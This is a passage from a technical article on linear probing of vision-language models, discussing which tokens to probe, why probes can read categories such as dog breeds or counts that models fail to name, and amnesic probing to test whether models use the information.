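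To compare directions across prompts, Mehrafarin and Konstas recommend using differences between class means, because a probe's weights vary with the training examples and may partly serve to cancel noise. For dog breeds, the researcher would subtract the mean state for basset hounds from the mean state for beagles under each prompt. In the two-breed example, the difference between A and B is (1, −1) under the anchor prompt. It stays (1, −1) after the shift, becomes (−1, 1) after the swap and becomes (0, 0) after the collapse, so its angle and length together identify all three changes.

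In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) made this kind of comparison in four text models, with and without background text. The directions separating true from false in the two conditions were almost at right angles in early layers and became more similar in the middle ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the angle between them was smallest near layer 15, then levelled off or grew, depending on the dataset. The 1/0 curve in LLaVA-1.5 peaks at a similar layer, but the tasks are so different that the comparison is only suggestive.

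A frozen probe can still work after the direction it relies on has rotated by a moderate angle. Tsatsos applied probes trained on four base models to versions of those models with further training. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on the main test set changed by no more than 0.027.

For LLaVA-1.5, the most informative result would be a drop in accuracy at layer 13 that remains after recentring but disappears after retraining. It would mean that the wording changes how the last token encodes the differences between breeds, which is much closer to what "lexical integration" implies. If recentring restored the accuracy, the simpler explanation would be that the new verb had added nearly the same vector to the last token's state for every photograph.

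## Does the result depend on which tokens are probed?

Yu and Lee trained all their probes on the last token, so their curves show the layer at which the breed becomes readable at the position where the model starts its answer. At each layer, LLaVA-1.5 also has a vector for each of 576 image patches and each token of the question, and a probe on any of these could give a different curve. Because of the causal mask, only the question tokens and the last token can combine the image with the question.

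### Four kinds of token, the same questions

Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, compared these choices directly in three models: LLaVA-NeXT 13B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-VL 32B. They wrote four sets of yes/no questions related to reading documents:

- **Visual attributes**, such as "Is the background black?"
- **Word recognition**, such as whether the text in an image is "Spencerlan" when it is really "Spencerian".
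- **Page structure**, such as whether a red box on a page contains a title.
- **Charts**, such as "Is Pale Green the minimum?"

The chart set had 74,913 training and 6,111 test examples, and the other sets had 100,000 and 10,000 each. "Yes" and "no" were equally common, so guessing scores 50%. Easy cases were filtered out by keeping only examples that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, got wrong, which removed 78% of the candidates.

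Each layer had four probes, trained on the average of the image tokens, the average of the question's tokens, the average of all tokens, and the last token. Accuracy for the image-token probe stayed close to 50% in most models and tasks. The question-token probe was often the most accurate in early layers but tended to lose accuracy near the end. Results for the average of all tokens varied widely. The last-token probe usually started with low accuracy, improved sharply at a few layers and reached the highest accuracy of the four. Within each model, these improvements came at about the same layers in every task, and they were larger for attributes and words than for page structure and charts.

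Probes on the last token were often most accurate at an intermediate layer. Tao, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already found this in older models in *Probing Multimodal Large Language Models for Global and Local Semantic Representations*. They asked four models whether a caption matched a photograph and trained probes on the last token. Each false caption was the one most similar to the true caption among 5,000 captions from other images. The best layer was the 9th of 24 in Kosmos-2, the 18th in Qwen-VL, the 20th in Emu and the 23rd in LaVIT, and accuracy declined towards the final layers in all four.

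Tao and colleagues suggest that the upper layers focus on the next word at the expense of the image and text as a whole. To test this, they prompted the models to list the objects in an image, either with no hint or after naming all but one of the types present. In the upper layers, probes for the missing object did better with the partial list, where the object's name was a likely next word. In the lowest layers, they did worse. With no hint, Kosmos-2 began its answer with "A" or "a" over 96% of the time, whether or not the image contained a person.

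This explanation is incomplete for the caption task, because the prompt ended in "Answer:" and the next word should have been the label. But if a model often answers wrongly, its upper layers may come to represent its own answer instead of the correct one. A probe trained on the correct answers would then become less accurate. This could have happened in Kawasaki and colleagues' models, whose answers were less accurate than their best probes in every task.

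### Why the image tokens scored near 50%

The low score for image tokens follows largely from the design of the experiment. Suppose a picture has a black background, and the dataset asks both "Is the background black?" and "Is the background white?" Because the image comes before the question, the causal mask makes the image tokens' representations identical in the two prompts. A probe on those tokens therefore has to give the same answer to both questions and get one wrong.

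More generally, let v be the averaged image vector and r(v) the share of questions about that image whose answer is "yes". The best accuracy that any probe on v could reach, linear or not, is

E[max(r(v), 1 − r(v))],

where E is the average over images. If "yes" and "no" are equally common for every image, this is exactly 50%, even if v encodes every colour perfectly. A higher score would mean that the picture alone gives away the answer, for example because the dataset asks about black backgrounds mostly when the background is black.

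Kawasaki and colleagues say the result may be due to the order of image and question, or to averaging. The order alone would explain it, so their finding does not show that image tokens lack visual information. A fairer test would use labels that depend only on the picture, such as dog breed, background colour, or the type of page element in the red box.

Question tokens have the opposite weakness, because the text may reveal the label. The false spellings in the word task came from the smaller model's misreadings, and a probe could do fairly well by recognising that "Spencerlan" is an unlikely word. The filter may also have left clues, because if the smaller model tended to say "yes" to a certain question whatever the image, the surviving examples of that question would mostly have the answer "no". A probe trained on the questions without the images would have measured both effects, but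 Kawasaki and colleagues don't report one. This check matters most for the high scores of question tokens in early layers.

### Training the layers where accuracy rises

Kawasaki and colleagues also used the last-token profile to decide which layers to fine-tune. The profile for Qwen2.5-VL 32B had two major rises in accuracy, so they divided the model's 64 layers into a lower group (0–12), a middle group (13–43) and an upper group (44–63). They trained various combinations of these groups on each task for ten epochs in total, sometimes training one group for five epochs and then another for five. The encoder and projector stayed frozen. The table gives the accuracy of the model's own answers, in percent.

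| Layers trained | Visual attributes | Words | Page structure | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 54.4 | 66.5 | 63.3 |
| Lower | 65.8 | 58.3 | 65.9 | 65.5 |
| Middle | 93.2 | 70.0 | 82.9 | 66.4 |
| Upper | 68.6 | 54.4 | 67.7 | 63.3 |
| All | 92.3 | 68.1 | 83.4 | 66.5 |
| Best of ten schedules | 95.6 | 74.7 | 88.3 | 70.3 |

Training only the middle layers worked about as well as training all of them, while training only the upper layers barely helped. The middle group is the largest, with 31 layers, but size can hardly explain why training the 20 upper layers helped so little. The best schedule always trained both the middle and lower layers, either together or one after the other. Its lead over training all layers is probably somewhat inflated because it is the highest of ten results.

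On two tests with free-form answers about documents, training the middle and upper layers together scored best by a small margin. On DocVQA, which scores how closely the answer's text matches the correct one, it reached 0.949, compared with 0.947 for training every layer and 0.938 for no training. It also took over a third less time than training every layer. The profile was thus a useful guide to where training helps. These results are only indirect evidence about where the original model processes images, because fine-tuning can give a layer a function it did not have before.

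### What an average loses

Averaging would be a problem even if the labels depended only on the picture. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* that many image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 are nearly the same for every photograph. They call some of these "sink" tokens, after the attention sinks of text models, which attract a lot of attention despite having little content. Others, about 30% of the total, are "dead" tokens, which receive little attention from the text tokens. The remaining 60% or so are "alive" tokens, which vary with the image and lie closer to the vectors of the model's vocabulary.

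Removing the dead tokens raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score on a set of benchmarks from 52.7 to 53.7. Removing the same number of other tokens at random lowered it to 50.1, and removing all the sinks left it almost unchanged at 52.8. This shows that the model does not need the sink and dead tokens on these benchmarks, but they may still contain some information about the image. The average sink vectors of different images had cosine similarities above 0.95 or 0.99, depending on the type of sink, but a probe on standardised vectors might detect the small differences between them. Training a probe on the dead tokens alone would show whether they contain information about the image.

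If 40% of the tokens say nothing about the image, an average over all of them might seem to be badly diluted. For a linear probe, the damage is smaller than that. Suppose m of the 576 tokens have the same vector c in every photograph. The average is then

(m/576) c + (1/576) × (sum of the other tokens).

If m is also the same in every photograph, the first term is a constant, which the probe's constants b can cancel. If m varies, it adds noise to the average, but only along c. The 60% figure may not apply to newer models, because Fan and colleagues did not find these repetitive groups in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL.

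Live tokens that show something other than the dog are probably a bigger problem. If every patch of a beagle has the value +1 along some direction and every patch of a basset hound has −1, a dog that fills a tenth of the picture contributes only +0.1 or −0.1 to the average. The background contributes an amount that varies between photographs, say normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The best threshold then identifies the breed correctly with probability Φ(0.1/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. That is 97.7% if σ is 0.05 but only 69.1% if σ is 0.2, even though any single patch of the dog is enough to identify the breed. A real probe can use directions in which backgrounds vary less, but a small dog in a cluttered room will remain difficult to identify.

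Averages work better for properties that are spread over the whole picture. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* used the cosine similarity of averaged image vectors alone to choose which of two pictures matched the artistic style of a third. Judging by its figures, the choice was correct for 81% of 234 questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Left, right and the last token

Averaging also discards much of the information about where things are. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* shows how much this can matter. It probed six models, each with fewer than four billion parameters, on simulated street scenes that were identical except for one feature. In one task, the probe had to tell which of a truck's two indicator lights was on.

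Probes trained on the average of all the vision encoder's patches did little better than chance. When the probes instead received separate averages for the left and right parts of the image, scores with the truck five metres away rose to about 85% for Ovis2.5 and 73% for Qwen3-VL, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. The encoder had therefore preserved the answer in the arrangement of the patches, which a single average discards.

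Inside the language model, the main probes received the average of the image tokens joined to the last token's hidden state. On the same scale, their scores for nearby trucks rose from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers. Because the two inputs were joined, these scores don't show which one was responsible for the rise. Separate probes on the last token alone, at the final layer, identified the light in 89 to 100% of cases, compared with 53 to 58% for probes on the encoder's averaged output. So the answer had reached the last token by the final layer. Attention probably extracted it from the arrangement of the patches and moved it to the last token in the middle layers, but confirming the timing would require probing the last token alone at each layer.

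The language model did not always help in this way. For a bicycle's direction of motion, probing Ovis2.5's averaged encoder output gave 86.2% and probing its last token gave 84.0%, a difference well within sampling error for 100 test images.

### One probe for every patch

Probing each image token separately avoids averaging. Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, did this for segmentation, which means labeling each part of an image as wall, bed, sky and so on. They combined Vicuna-7B with three different vision encoders, following LLaVA-1.5's training procedure. At each stage, a single linear probe assigned every patch to one of 150 classes based on that patch's vector alone.

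For each class, they divided the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area the two regions cover, then averaged the results over classes. The scores below are percentages. The encoder scores were calculated from the differences that Wu and colleagues report.

| Vision encoder | Encoder output | Projector output | Best language-model layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.4 | 33.2 | 40.7 |
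| SigLIP | 38.7 | 31.4 | 35.4 |
| DINOv2 | 45.6 | 42.9 | 44.5 |

The projector made the classes harder to decode with a linear probe in all three models, and the language model then made them easier to decode again. Probe accuracy ended up higher than at the encoder only with CLIP. The drop-off at the projector can't be a loss of the information that the language model later recovered from the picture, because these image tokens never receive the question and, by the data processing inequality, that information must still have been present in the projector's output vectors.

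The improvement was sharpest in the early layers of the language model and levelled off in the middle and late ones. This complicates Yu and Lee's account, in which the last token begins to receive visual information in layers 1–4. If the image tokens are also changing quickly in those layers, accuracy at the last token could rise either because more information is reaching it or because the image tokens' vectors have become easier to read.

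To find out what drives the improvement, Wu and colleagues blocked attention between patches. In some images, the probe labelled parts of a ceiling as sky. When no image token could attend to the patches labelled "sky", these errors disappeared in earlier layers than usual. When no image token could attend to the patches correctly labelled "ceiling", more of the errors persisted. The simplest interpretation is that attending to a patch shifts other patches' representations towards its class, whether or not that class is correct. This would help on average as long as most of the labels are correct. Some of the change may occur because blocking attention produces hidden states unlike those the probes were trained on, but that would not easily explain why the two interventions had opposite effects.

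A patch's position also affects how well a probe can read its class. The first image token, in the top left corner, cannot attend to any other patch. The probe identified its class correctly in 62.0% of images, compared with 76.3% in a version of the model trained with attention in both directions between image tokens. This gap of 14.3 points fell to 10.8 for the second patch and 8.6 for the third, and it shrank further along the sequence. Anyone who probes a single image token should therefore check whether different classes tend to appear in different parts of the image.

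The result also depends on what a researcher looks for in a patch. Fan and colleagues checked whether an object's name was among the vocabulary vectors closest to each patch inside the object's bounding box. It was for only about 2% of these patches at the input and about 10% after layer 7. Wu and colleagues' trained probes did far better even on the disadvantaged first patch, although their classes included large surfaces such as walls and floors. Failing to find a matching word is therefore poor evidence that a patch lacks information about its object.

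### What the image tokens offer to later positions

When the last token attends to a patch, it receives that patch's value vector, which the layer computes from the patch's hidden state. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* tested these value vectors in every layer of three models. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, which has 28 layers, average segmentation performance peaked at layers 14–15 and then dropped steeply, though individual tasks peaked nearer to layer 17 or 18. On tasks that required matching the same point on an object across two images or video frames, performance rose sharply in layers 7–10 and declined afterwards.

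This decline doesn't necessarily conflict with the plateau that Wu and colleagues found. A value vector is a linear projection of the normalised hidden state, so it can leave out information that the hidden state retains. The late layers may pass less spatial detail to the positions that attend to the image. The readout also differs, since only one of the six tasks involved training a linear classifier and the others mostly compared vectors directly. A decline may therefore mean that matching vectors are no longer close together, even if a trained probe could still recover the information.

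The study also put text before the image, which lets the image tokens use that text. For highway scenes at night, an accurate description of the setting raised the segmentation score from 63.4 to 68.2. An unrelated sentence gave 63.2 and a false description 62.1. The profile of the image tokens is therefore independent of the text only when the text before the image stays the same.

### Matching the tokens to the claim

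| Claim | Tokens to probe | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The language model makes the contents of a patch easier to read | Each image token separately, with the encoder and projector for comparison | Early patches have less context |
| The picture as a whole has some property, such as a style | Average of the image tokens | A low score may come from the averaging |
| The image tokens preserve a spatial relation | Separate averages for each region, or individual patches | The regions must be fine enough to show the relation |
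| The model has connected the image with a word in the question | The token of that word or a later one | The question alone may predict the label |
| The information has reached the point where the answer begins | The last token alone | In late layers, the next word may dominate |

As a rule, it should be possible to determine the label from what the chosen tokens can attend to, and the conclusion should apply only to those tokens. For example, a last-token curve for dog breeds can show around which layer the breed becomes readable at that token. To claim that the language model itself makes the breed easier to recognise, a researcher would also need the curve for the patches that show the dog.

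## Why can a probe read a category that the model fails to name?

A linear probe can often identify a flower's species from a model's hidden states when the model itself gives the wrong name or only answers "flower". Kawasaki and colleagues found a similar gap between probes and answers in document tasks, and Yoshida and colleagues found one for the edges in diagrams. The gap can be especially wide for fine-grained categories such as dog breeds.

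The language model may lose the information about the category, or keep it without using it. It may never have learned to connect the look of a beagle with the word "beagle". The comparison may also be unfair, because the probe learns from labelled examples of the task and the model does not.

### Probes and answers on the same photographs

In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B "What type of object is in this photo?" about photographs from several public datasets. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the class name. They then trained linear probes on the last layer's output at the last token, using the same question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

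| Method | Trained on labelled images from the dataset? | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Flowers102 (102 classes) | Stanford Cars (196 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's free answer | No | 22.8 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| Class name to which LLaVA gives the highest probability | No | 34.8 | 14.5 | 26.7 |
| The same idea, corrected for names that are likely without the image | No | 47.6 | 26.8 | 48.8 |
| CLIP, matching the image to class names | No | 74.8 | 76.0 | 77.5 |
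| Linear probe on LLaVA's last token | Yes | 76.9 | 94.5 | 81.0 |
| LLaVA's free answer after training the projector | Yes | 85.7 | 97.6 | 90.4 |
| Linear classifier on CLIP | Yes | 85.2 | 98.6 | 91.5 |

The probes scored 54 to 89 percentage points higher than the free answers. Zhang and colleagues reported the best score that each probe reached on the validation images. This biases the probe results upwards, but the bias is probably far too small to matter here.

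The probes also score 4 to 11 points below a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP, so some of the information has become harder to read by the time it reaches the last token. This loss is small compared with the gap between the probes and the model's answers.

### Why another study found the breeds mostly gone

*Response Wide Shut?* tested the same model on photographs from Stanford Dogs. Probes identified the breed 91.9% of the time from the encoder's output, 88.7% from the projector's output, and 25.9% from the language model's output. The model's written answers were correct 19.9% of the time. The paper concludes that the breed information is lost in the language model, whereas Zhang and colleagues conclude that the last layer preserves most of what classification requires.

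The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Zhang and colleagues | *Response Wide Shut?* |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens probed | Last token of the prompt, or the average of all its tokens | Average of the tokens in the model's response |
| Prompt | Open question | Question with a list of choices and a request for one word |
| Fine-grained classes | 102 flowers, 196 cars | 15 dog breeds, 15 bird species |
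| Training images | About 2,000 flowers, 8,100 cars | 1,500 dogs, 500 birds |
| Probe training | 500 passes through the data, best validation score reported | Single-layer logistic regression |
| Accuracy in the language model | 94.5% and 81.0% at the last token | 25.9% and 34.1% |

The amount of training data is unlikely to explain the conflicting results. The dog probe had about 100 training images per breed, while the flower probe had only about 20 per class and many more classes to distinguish.

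The choice of tokens is a more likely cause. Once the model has begun its answer, its hidden states have to represent the words it has produced and the next word. If LLaVA answers "dog" for most of the photographs, the averaged states may be almost the same for every breed. The last token of the prompt comes before the answer, and in the late layers it may still hold many visual details that have little effect on the answer's first word.

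Other results in *Response Wide Shut?* are consistent with the probe mostly detecting which answer the model gave. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the response probe and the written answer both scored 81.0% on counting, and they scored 34.1% and 34.6% respectively on birds. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, both scored 81.2% on counting and 94.1% on everyday objects. InstructBLIP, which has a different projector, is an exception. Its response probe scored 60.7% on birds, while its answers scored 13.0%. So in at least some models, response tokens can hold much more information than the written answer shows.

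The choice of token also affected Zhang and colleagues' results. On Flowers102, their probes scored 94.5% at the last token and 96.2% on the average of all tokens, but only 17% to 26% at each of five token positions between the 100th and the 500th.

A real difference between dogs and flowers could still contribute to the conflict between the results. Roughly 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a probe could score 26% on dogs and 84% on everything else and still average 77%. Training probes on the prompt's last token and on the response tokens, with the same 15 breeds and the same question, would show how much of the conflict comes from the choice of tokens.

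### What the probe gets that the model does not

A probe chooses from a fixed set of classes and never has to produce a name. If a researcher replaced "beagle" and "basset hound" with the numbers 1 and 2, the probe would score the same. A person who had never heard of either breed could also learn to sort photographs of them into two piles. Probe accuracy measures whether the classes can be told apart, but the model must also produce the right word to answer correctly.

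The scoring of free answers can exaggerate this difference. Class names in Stanford Cars include the make, model and year, so an answer that gives only the make and model counts as wrong. GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model, scored 0.1% on free answers but 58.2% when the prompt listed the classes. LLaVA's 0.0% is therefore a poor measure of how well it recognises cars.

To remove the problem of format, Zhang and colleagues calculated how probable LLaVA found each class name and chose the most probable. They also tried a correction for names that are common in text anyway:

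score = t × P(name | image, question) + (1 − t) × P(name | question).

When t is above 1, the second term is negative, so a name gets a lower score if the question alone makes it likely. With this correction, accuracy rose to 48.8% on Stanford Cars, closing 60% of the gap to the probe, and to 26.8% on Flowers102, closing only 24%.

LLaVA was less accurate than the probe even when the prompt offered only two flower names, one of them correct. It chose correctly 67.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing, while the probe chose among 102 flowers and was right 94.5% of the time. If LLaVA had recognised the flowers but could not recall their names, it should have done well with two options, so it often seems not to have known which name belonged to which flower.

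*Response Wide Shut?* also gave the model a list, but it may have caused another problem by asking LLaVA for a one-word answer. Seven of the 15 breed names, such as "Rhodesian ridgeback", have more than one word. The scoring then used the choice that best matched the model's answer. If LLaVA answered "dog", the closest match may have been "Maltese dog", whatever the photograph showed.

The probe's biggest advantage is its labelled training images, but these categories can be named reasonably well without them. CLIP identified 76.0% of the flowers without using any labelled images from the dataset, by comparing each photograph's vector with the vectors of the class names. It also identified the breed in 84.0% of the photographs of 15 dog breeds, compared with 19.9% for LLaVA.

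CLIP learned category names such as "beagle" from its training captions, but LLaVA keeps only CLIP's image encoder and uses Vicuna for text. Although Vicuna may have learned a lot about beagles from text, LLaVA still has to learn in its own training which image vectors correspond to the word.

The model can also be trained on the same labelled images as the probe. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA's projector to make the frozen language model generate the class name. The model's free answers then reached 97.6% on flowers and 90.4% on cars, within about one point of a linear classifier on CLIP. With equal training, the gap disappears, so the original comparison was a fair test of what the model could already do, but not of what it could learn.

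### Learning what things are called

If the model fails because it hasn't learned to link what it sees to the category's name, its accuracy should rise with how often that name appeared in training. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each ImageNet class name appeared in LLaVA's training data. The model scored 82.7% on classes whose names appeared more than 10,000 times and 3.0% on those whose names appeared fewer than 10 times. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76.

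Visual difficulty is unlikely to explain why the model has more trouble naming rare classes, because the same frequencies had a correlation of only −0.13 with CLIP's accuracy. However, names that are common in LLaVA's training data are probably also common in Vicuna's training text, so correlation alone cannot show which kind of data matters.

The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence because they changed the image data directly. The training examples did not have to be classification questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained on captions that mentioned the class, such as "A guinea pig playing in the grass", accuracy reached 92.0% on flowers and 85.4% on cars.

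The model could also use the class names it had learned to answer other questions. It was tested on multiple-choice questions about ImageNet objects that were not named in the questions, for example about an animal's native region. Training on ImageNet together with LLaVA's original instruction data raised accuracy from 38.0% to 49.8%. Without this training, the model scored 55.9% when given the correct class name, so learning to recognise the objects closed about two thirds of the gap. Training on ImageNet alone lowered the score to 30.6%, probably because the model forgot some of its other skills.

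*Response Wide Shut?* found that dog breeds were rare in LLaVA's training too. Only about 1,100 of LLaVA's 665,000 instruction examples (0.17%) were about fine-grained dog breeds. A larger language model helped but did not close the gap. The 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT named 49.4% of the dogs correctly, compared with 31.0% for the 7B version. The larger model's response probe scored 51.3%, far below the 86.9% at its projector.

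*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether names still matter in Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, newer models trained on far more images. Each model received two photographs and had to match a point marked in the first to one of four points in the second, which did not require naming anything. Some points had familiar names, such as a bicycle's pedal, while others did not, such as the place where two tubes of its frame meet.

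For comparison, Shahgir and colleagues used the language model's best layer to choose the point whose image tokens were most similar to those of the marked point. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this readout scored 68.6% on named points and 61.6% on unnamed ones, while the model's best answers scored 65.3% and 47.9%. The gap was 3.3 percentage points when the part had a name and 13.7 when it did not. The smallest InternVL3.5 model showed the opposite pattern, but its direct answers were close to guessing even on named points.

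Named parts may also be more distinctive in ways that subtracting the readout's score does not fully remove. To hold the visual difficulty constant, the researchers drew random squiggles and taught Qwen3-VL-2B arbitrary names for them. They trained it only on single images, never on matching shapes across two images. Accuracy on the matching task still rose from 29.0% to 62.8% with random strings as names, 70.2% with human names and 86.0% with the names of ordinary objects. All three kinds of name also helped Gemma 3 4B, but random strings helped it most.

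The evidence for a missing link is strong for LLaVA-1.5 on flowers and cars. A missing link is probably also the main reason LLaVA-1.5 fails to name dog breeds, given how few examples it received, but none of these studies repeated the fine-tuning test on Stanford Dogs. For newer models, the squiggle results show that having a name can matter a great deal, but not how often such a model lacks the name of a real breed.

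### When the task is to compare

Some visual tasks do not require the model to know any category names. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested six such tasks, including matching points between photographs, judging which of two objects is closer and choosing the painting with the most similar style. They used four vision encoders, each connected to Vicuna by a trained projector. The encoders stayed frozen, so each had the same weights alone as inside the multimodal model.

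With DINOv2 as the encoder, a direct readout matched points across changes of lighting or viewpoint 81.9% of the time. The full model answered correctly 17.0% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. For depth, the readout scored 88.7% and the full model 65.3%, with 50% expected from guessing. The models' answers were distributed in much the same way when the researchers replaced the photographs with a blank image, which suggests that habits such as preferring the letter A strongly influenced the answers.

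Only the depth test used a readout trained on labelled examples, so the usual objection about training does not apply to the others. But the readouts had a different advantage, because the researchers knew where the marked points were and wrote a rule to compare the vectors there. The multimodal model had to find the marks in the image, identify what kind of match the question required and then make the comparison.

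Loss of information is an unlikely explanation. In the four tasks that Fu and colleagues followed through the model, the readouts generally kept working in the projector and most of the language model's layers, though accuracy with DINOv2 dropped in the last layer for some tasks. Awkward wording was not the main problem either, since learning extra input vectors for the prompt from 1,000 examples improved the answers only a little.

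They then trained the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, changing the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model helped most on most tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that training the projector was enough, but the tasks require different things. The projector can turn the vectors for a flower into ones that lead Vicuna to the right name. But it handles each patch separately, so it cannot compare a point in one photograph with a point in another, which attention in the language model can do.

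Shahgir and colleagues found that models can learn this kind of comparison without names. After training on 1,000 pairs of images with squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B matched 98.7% of new squiggles of the same complexity. Its score on mazes rose from 24–37% before training to 62.8–99.4% after, depending on the mazes' complexity. The model had no names for these mazes and had never trained on any, so it had probably learned to compare shapes directly.

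A model can also fail to use information when the evidence is in one small part of a picture. According to *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026), deep layers often attend to the relevant region even when the model answers incorrectly. Attention to a region does not prove that the model has extracted the right detail, but using masking to highlight these regions improved accuracy without any training in models from four families. This suggests that the models had been underusing evidence they had already located.

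Better visual representations may still help a model answer correctly. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* reports that models whose image value vectors were better for segmentation also tended to answer perception questions better. The models also differed in size and version, so this correlation does not show that the vectors caused the better answers.

### A readable count and a wrong answer

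Missing vocabulary cannot easily explain errors in counting, since language models can already produce the words for one to nine. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) asked two InternVL2 and two Qwen3-VL models to count the objects in generated images, each showing one to nine objects on a white background. At each layer, they trained some probes on the last token to predict the true count and others to predict the model's answer.

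Across the four models, most types of probe predicted the true count with F1 scores above 80%. The weakest probe had to predict the count as a single weighted sum, but a linear probe with separate weights for each number did well, so the count was linearly decodable. The models' own accuracy ranged from 24% for InternVL2-1B on one dataset to 92% for Qwen3-VL-8B on another.

The performance of probes for the true count levelled off at earlier layers, while that of probes for the model's answer peaked near the final layer. El-Shangiti and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes the correct count well before it selects an answer. They also compared the directions used by the two kinds of probe. Let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span the main directions in the weights of the true-count probe, and let V be the same for the answer probe. Their similarity score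 is the average of the singular values of UᵀV. It is 1 if both probes use the same directions and 0 if every direction used by one is perpendicular to every direction used by the other.

The score was close to 0 for the nonlinear probes. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it appears, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular, and a probe's weights can vary with its training sample. A useful baseline would be the similarity between two true-count probes trained on different halves of the data.

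For the smallest model, InternVL2-1B, probes trained to predict the model's own answer scored only 60 to 65%. If the answer begins with the digit, the model's output matrix is already a linear rule that predicts this digit from the last layer without error. In that case, the probes failed to find a rule that exists, perhaps because each dataset provided only 936 training images.

El-Shangiti and colleagues then tested whether the probe's directions affect the answer. They shifted the last token's hidden state in the direction w(y) − w(ŷ), where w(y) is the probe's weight vector for the true count and w(ŷ) is its weight vector for the model's original answer. On one dataset, this raised InternVL2-1B's accuracy from about 27% to 46%, while random shifts of the same size did not help, which shows that the probe's directions influence the answer. But the researchers needed the true count to choose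 the direction, so the result does not show that the model had the right count available and failed to use it.

They also trained detectors to predict from the hidden state whether an answer was wrong. When a detector predicted an error, they showed the model its previous answer with the comment "That's definitely wrong" and had it try again. The largest average gain was for InternVL2-4B, from 34.6% to 50.2% on one dataset. Much of this gain came from asking again, because challenging the same number of randomly chosen answers raised accuracy to 45.7%. For InternVL2-1B on the same images, random challenges lowered accuracy from 26.5% to 24.0%, but challenging the answers flagged by the detector raised it to 31.8%.

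## Does the model use the information that a probe finds?

A probe at layer 20 depends only on the hidden states at that layer and the labels. If a researcher replaced all the later layers with random weights, the probe would score the same, even though the model could no longer name anything in an image. Evidence that the model uses the information therefore has to come from interventions on the hidden states.

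Models also retain information that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small text models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help. Probes of these models still correctly classified 78 to 83% of new sentences as past or present, against 50% for guessing. Probes of models trained on the same amount of ordinary data classified 80 to 83% correctly.

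Much of this tense information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. When the models started with random word vectors instead, probe accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, but it was still similar whether or not tense could help with the task. In another test, models had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, though less well when the models' vectors were shorter. A multimodal LLM with 4,096 numbers per position probably has room for many details that the task doesn't require, such as a dog's breed when the question is only whether the photograph shows an animal.

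### Removing what the probe reads

If a model uses a property, removing that property from its hidden states should damage its output. This is the idea behind amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested on the text model BERT. They first trained a linear probe for the property, then removed the part of each hidden state that the probe's weights could detect. For a probe with a single weight vector w of length 1, this means replacing h with

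h′ = h − (w·h)w.

A new probe may still find the property in h′, so they trained one, removed its directions too, and repeated this until probes were at most one percentage point more accurate than always choosing the most common class. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection.

Removing many directions can damage a model regardless of what they encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, where the vectors have 768 entries. BERT normally predicted 94% of the words correctly, because the words were visible in its input.

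| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
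| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information did much more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT's final step relies on it. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest, because removing that information meant removing 738 of the vector's 768 directions, and removing random directions was almost as harmful.

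The paper also reports that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction. This is weak evidence, because the paper tested only six properties and removed a different number of directions for each. The phrase-boundary result is more convincing because it clearly shows that a probe can read information that the final step didn't need.

Running the test at each layer shows that probe accuracy may not reveal where the model relies most on a piece of information. When the words were visible, probes could read the broad part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing this information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, where word-prediction accuracy fell by 41 points.

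Even if removing information from early layers does less damage, the model may still use that information there. After Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes at later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers can use what remains to make parts of speech linearly readable again.

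### Why removing one direction is not enough

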